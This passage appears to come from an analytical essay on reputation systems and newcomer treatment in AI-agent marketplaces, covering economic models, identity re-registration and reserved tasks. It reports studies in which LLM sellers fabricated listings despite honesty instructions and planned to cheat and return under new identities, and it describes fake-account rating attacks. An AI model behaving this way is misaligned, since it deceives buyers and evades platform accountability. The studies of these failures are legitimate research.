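The developer or operator of an AI agent pays for the quality of its work. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator who decides each period how much to spend on quality. Good work improves the agent's rating, and a good rating brings in more business when it rests on a long record. An honest operator therefore spends at least as much on an agent with a long record as on one with the same rating and a short record. Newcomers may then do worse work because buyers give their ratings little weight. This is close to Arrow's mechanism, but unlike a worker's group membership, newcomer status ends as the agent builds a record.

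A low opinion of a base model is less likely to be self-fulfilling than a low opinion of a group of workers. No single worker in Coate and Loury's model can change employers' opinion of the group, but the company behind a base model can improve every agent that uses it at once, publish test results and charge less until buyers are convinced. Small firms that build agents on a free model are more like the workers, because each gets only a little of the credit when its good work improves the model's reputation.

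Losing work also does less direct harm to an agent's skills than to a person's. Someone who can't get a first job misses the experience it would have given them, while a model without customers stays as good as it was. It falls behind only if its rivals use their income or task records to improve, and nobody appears to have measured how much that matters.

### Whether buyers learn about the agents they pass over

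Feedback is selective here too. In Ramji and colleagues' system, a new provider has no rating until a buyer with a supplier in common adopts it. But a platform can run every candidate agent on the same tasks before anyone hires it, which no employer can do with people. Gao and colleagues did this with a fifth of their tasks. These tests are limited because developers can tune agents to pass them.

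Thin records are also noisy. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that can't check sellers' claims and sees only complaints. Under competitive pressure, AI sellers made things up in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest. Penalizing every complaint would also hurt honest sellers, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold, about 7.5 percent of sales in their setting.

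This protects an honest seller with thousands of sales better than one with ten. If 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the small seller has a 40 percent chance of at least one complaint, and one complaint in ten sales is already over the threshold. Like Phelps's applicants with the noisier test, the small seller is judged on a less reliable signal.

### Starting again under a new name

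An operator can often re-register an agent that has a bad reputation, whereas a person can't easily leave a group that has one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list an agent or rate someone else's. The registry opened in January 2026 and had more than 170,000 identities on three blockchains by mid-May. Only 3 to 15 percent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

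The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but owners can open other accounts and rate them from there. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. When they removed the reviews from those accounts, between 16 and 87 percent of rated agents had no valid ratings left.

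If agents can easily change identities, they can escape unfair records, but cheats can also pass as newcomers. Suppose 100 honest agents enter a market each month and 50 cheats return under new names. A third of apparent newcomers are then cheats, so buyers have good reason to be wary. If their caution drives away half of the honest entrants, cheats make up half of the newcomers, and buyers have even more reason to be wary. Their low opinion of newcomers is therefore self-fulfilling, even though no honest agent has become worse.

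Language models can plan this kind of behaviour without being told to cheat. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers in a market where ratings appeared after a delay. When questioned before acting, the sellers said they intended to exploit the early period without ratings in 43.4 percent of cases, and to return under a new identity in 63.4 percent. Every seller planned to cheat before leaving the market. These are stated intentions from five runs with one older model.

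Gatta and colleagues work out when an operator would rather keep a good name. If records change very slowly, honesty pays when

*f* × *v* ÷ (1 − β) ≥ θ × *v* − *k* + β × *V*₀

Here *v* is the business the agent handles each period, *f* is its fee as a share of that business, and θ is the share it could steal. Restarting costs *k*, and β is the weight the operator puts on next period's income compared with this period's. The left side is the value of earning fees forever, and the right side is the value of stealing once and restarting with a new identity worth *V*₀.

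A better reputation brings an agent more fees but also gives it more to steal. Without a deposit, the temptation to steal falls as reputation grows only if the stealable share, θ, is less than *f* ÷ (1 − β), where *f* is the fee. In Gatta and colleagues' main numerical example, the fee is 6 percent and the stealable share is 70 percent. If β is 0.95, the limit is 120 percent, so agents become less tempted as their reputation grows. If β is 0.9, the limit is 60 percent, and the most trusted agents are the most tempted to steal.

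### Reserving tasks for newcomers

A platform could set aside some tasks for agents without a record. The ranking rule in *Internet 3.0* (2025) does something similar by guaranteeing every agent some visibility, either the same amount for all or more for agents with a certificate.

Suppose each newcomer gets 20 reserved tasks and must complete at least 18 to qualify for ordinary work. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of qualifying, while one that succeeds 70 percent of the time has less than a 4 percent chance. Good newcomers could then compete without further help, at least until their developers changed the underlying model and made the record out of date.

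The help can be temporary for each agent, but the reserve would have to be permanent because new agents without records will keep arriving. A reserve for a particular base model or developer might be needed for only a limited period, if buyers use what they learn about its current agents to judge later ones.

The trial would be weaker if operators could easily register new identities. The operator of the agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time could keep registering it under new identities until it qualified, which would take 28 identities on average. If the platform divided the reserved tasks equally among identities, an operator that added 9,000 identities to a market with 1,000 genuine newcomers would get 90 percent of the tasks.

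A generous reserve also makes a fresh identity more valuable, which raises *V*₀ in the condition for honesty. In Gatta and colleagues' example, restarting costs 5 percent of the business a fully established agent handles each period. With β at 0.95, the condition gives two limits:

- If a new identity gets more than about 8 percent of an established agent's business, its operator earns more by stealing and restarting every period than by working honestly.
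- If it gets more than about 11 percent, even a fully established agent gains by giving up its good name and doing the same.

An honest newcomer that expected its record to grow quickly would have more to lose, so the first limit is probably too low for fast-moving markets. Still, although poor treatment of newcomers shuts out good agents, it is also part of the punishment that keeps established agents honest. The platform therefore faces a conflict that doesn't arise in the hiring models.

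Requiring agents to post a deposit that they lose if they cheat would ease this conflict. If the deposit equalled 30 percent of the business an agent handled, the first limit would rise from about 8 to almost 15 percent, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. In Lei and colleagues' market, letting sellers back their claims with deposits cut fraudulent sales from 46 to 14 per run. But deposits are hardest on newcomers with little money. Gatta and colleagues also find that a higher deposit never leads honest operators to spend more on quality and can lead them to spend less.

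The platform could also limit how much trust new identities receive. In *AgentValve* (2026), creating more fake identities doesn't increase the credit that honest agents extend to the group behind them. Ramji and colleagues estimate that a cheat would have to spend $8,259 to reach the top of the list for all 813 buyers under their best rule, compared with $358 under a rule that counts how many similar buyers use a provider. Both systems depend on existing connections, though, which an honest newcomer may not have.

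Giving the reserve to verified operators rather than to identities would probably be safer, because registering an agent again would then bring no extra tasks. The platform could also use tasks with known answers and little money at stake, so a cheat would have almost nothing to steal.

### Efficiency and fairness

A reserve could improve efficiency because buyers may be missing good agents. Under optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation could raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points on their three sets of tasks. Better information about newcomers could provide only part of that gain. Each buyer would prefer that others take the risk of trying newcomers, so the platform may have to pay for the trials.

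The case for fairness is different for AI agents than for human applicants. Nothing in the economic models implies that every base model should get the same share of tasks, and a developer can copy, rename or retire an agent. Unless agents have interests of their own that count, the losses fall mainly on developers and users. A small developer that can't get its first customers has the same complaint as any new firm facing established rivals. If a large company's agents pass work to the company's own models, competing developers lose income and the track record they need to win later work. Users may then pay more or get worse results.

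People's livelihoods can also depend on the agents that act for them. If customers' agents take the first offer they receive, a restaurant with a slow agent loses business even if its food is good. If slow or unrated agents were more common among businesses owned by a disadvantaged group, that group would lose more business than others.
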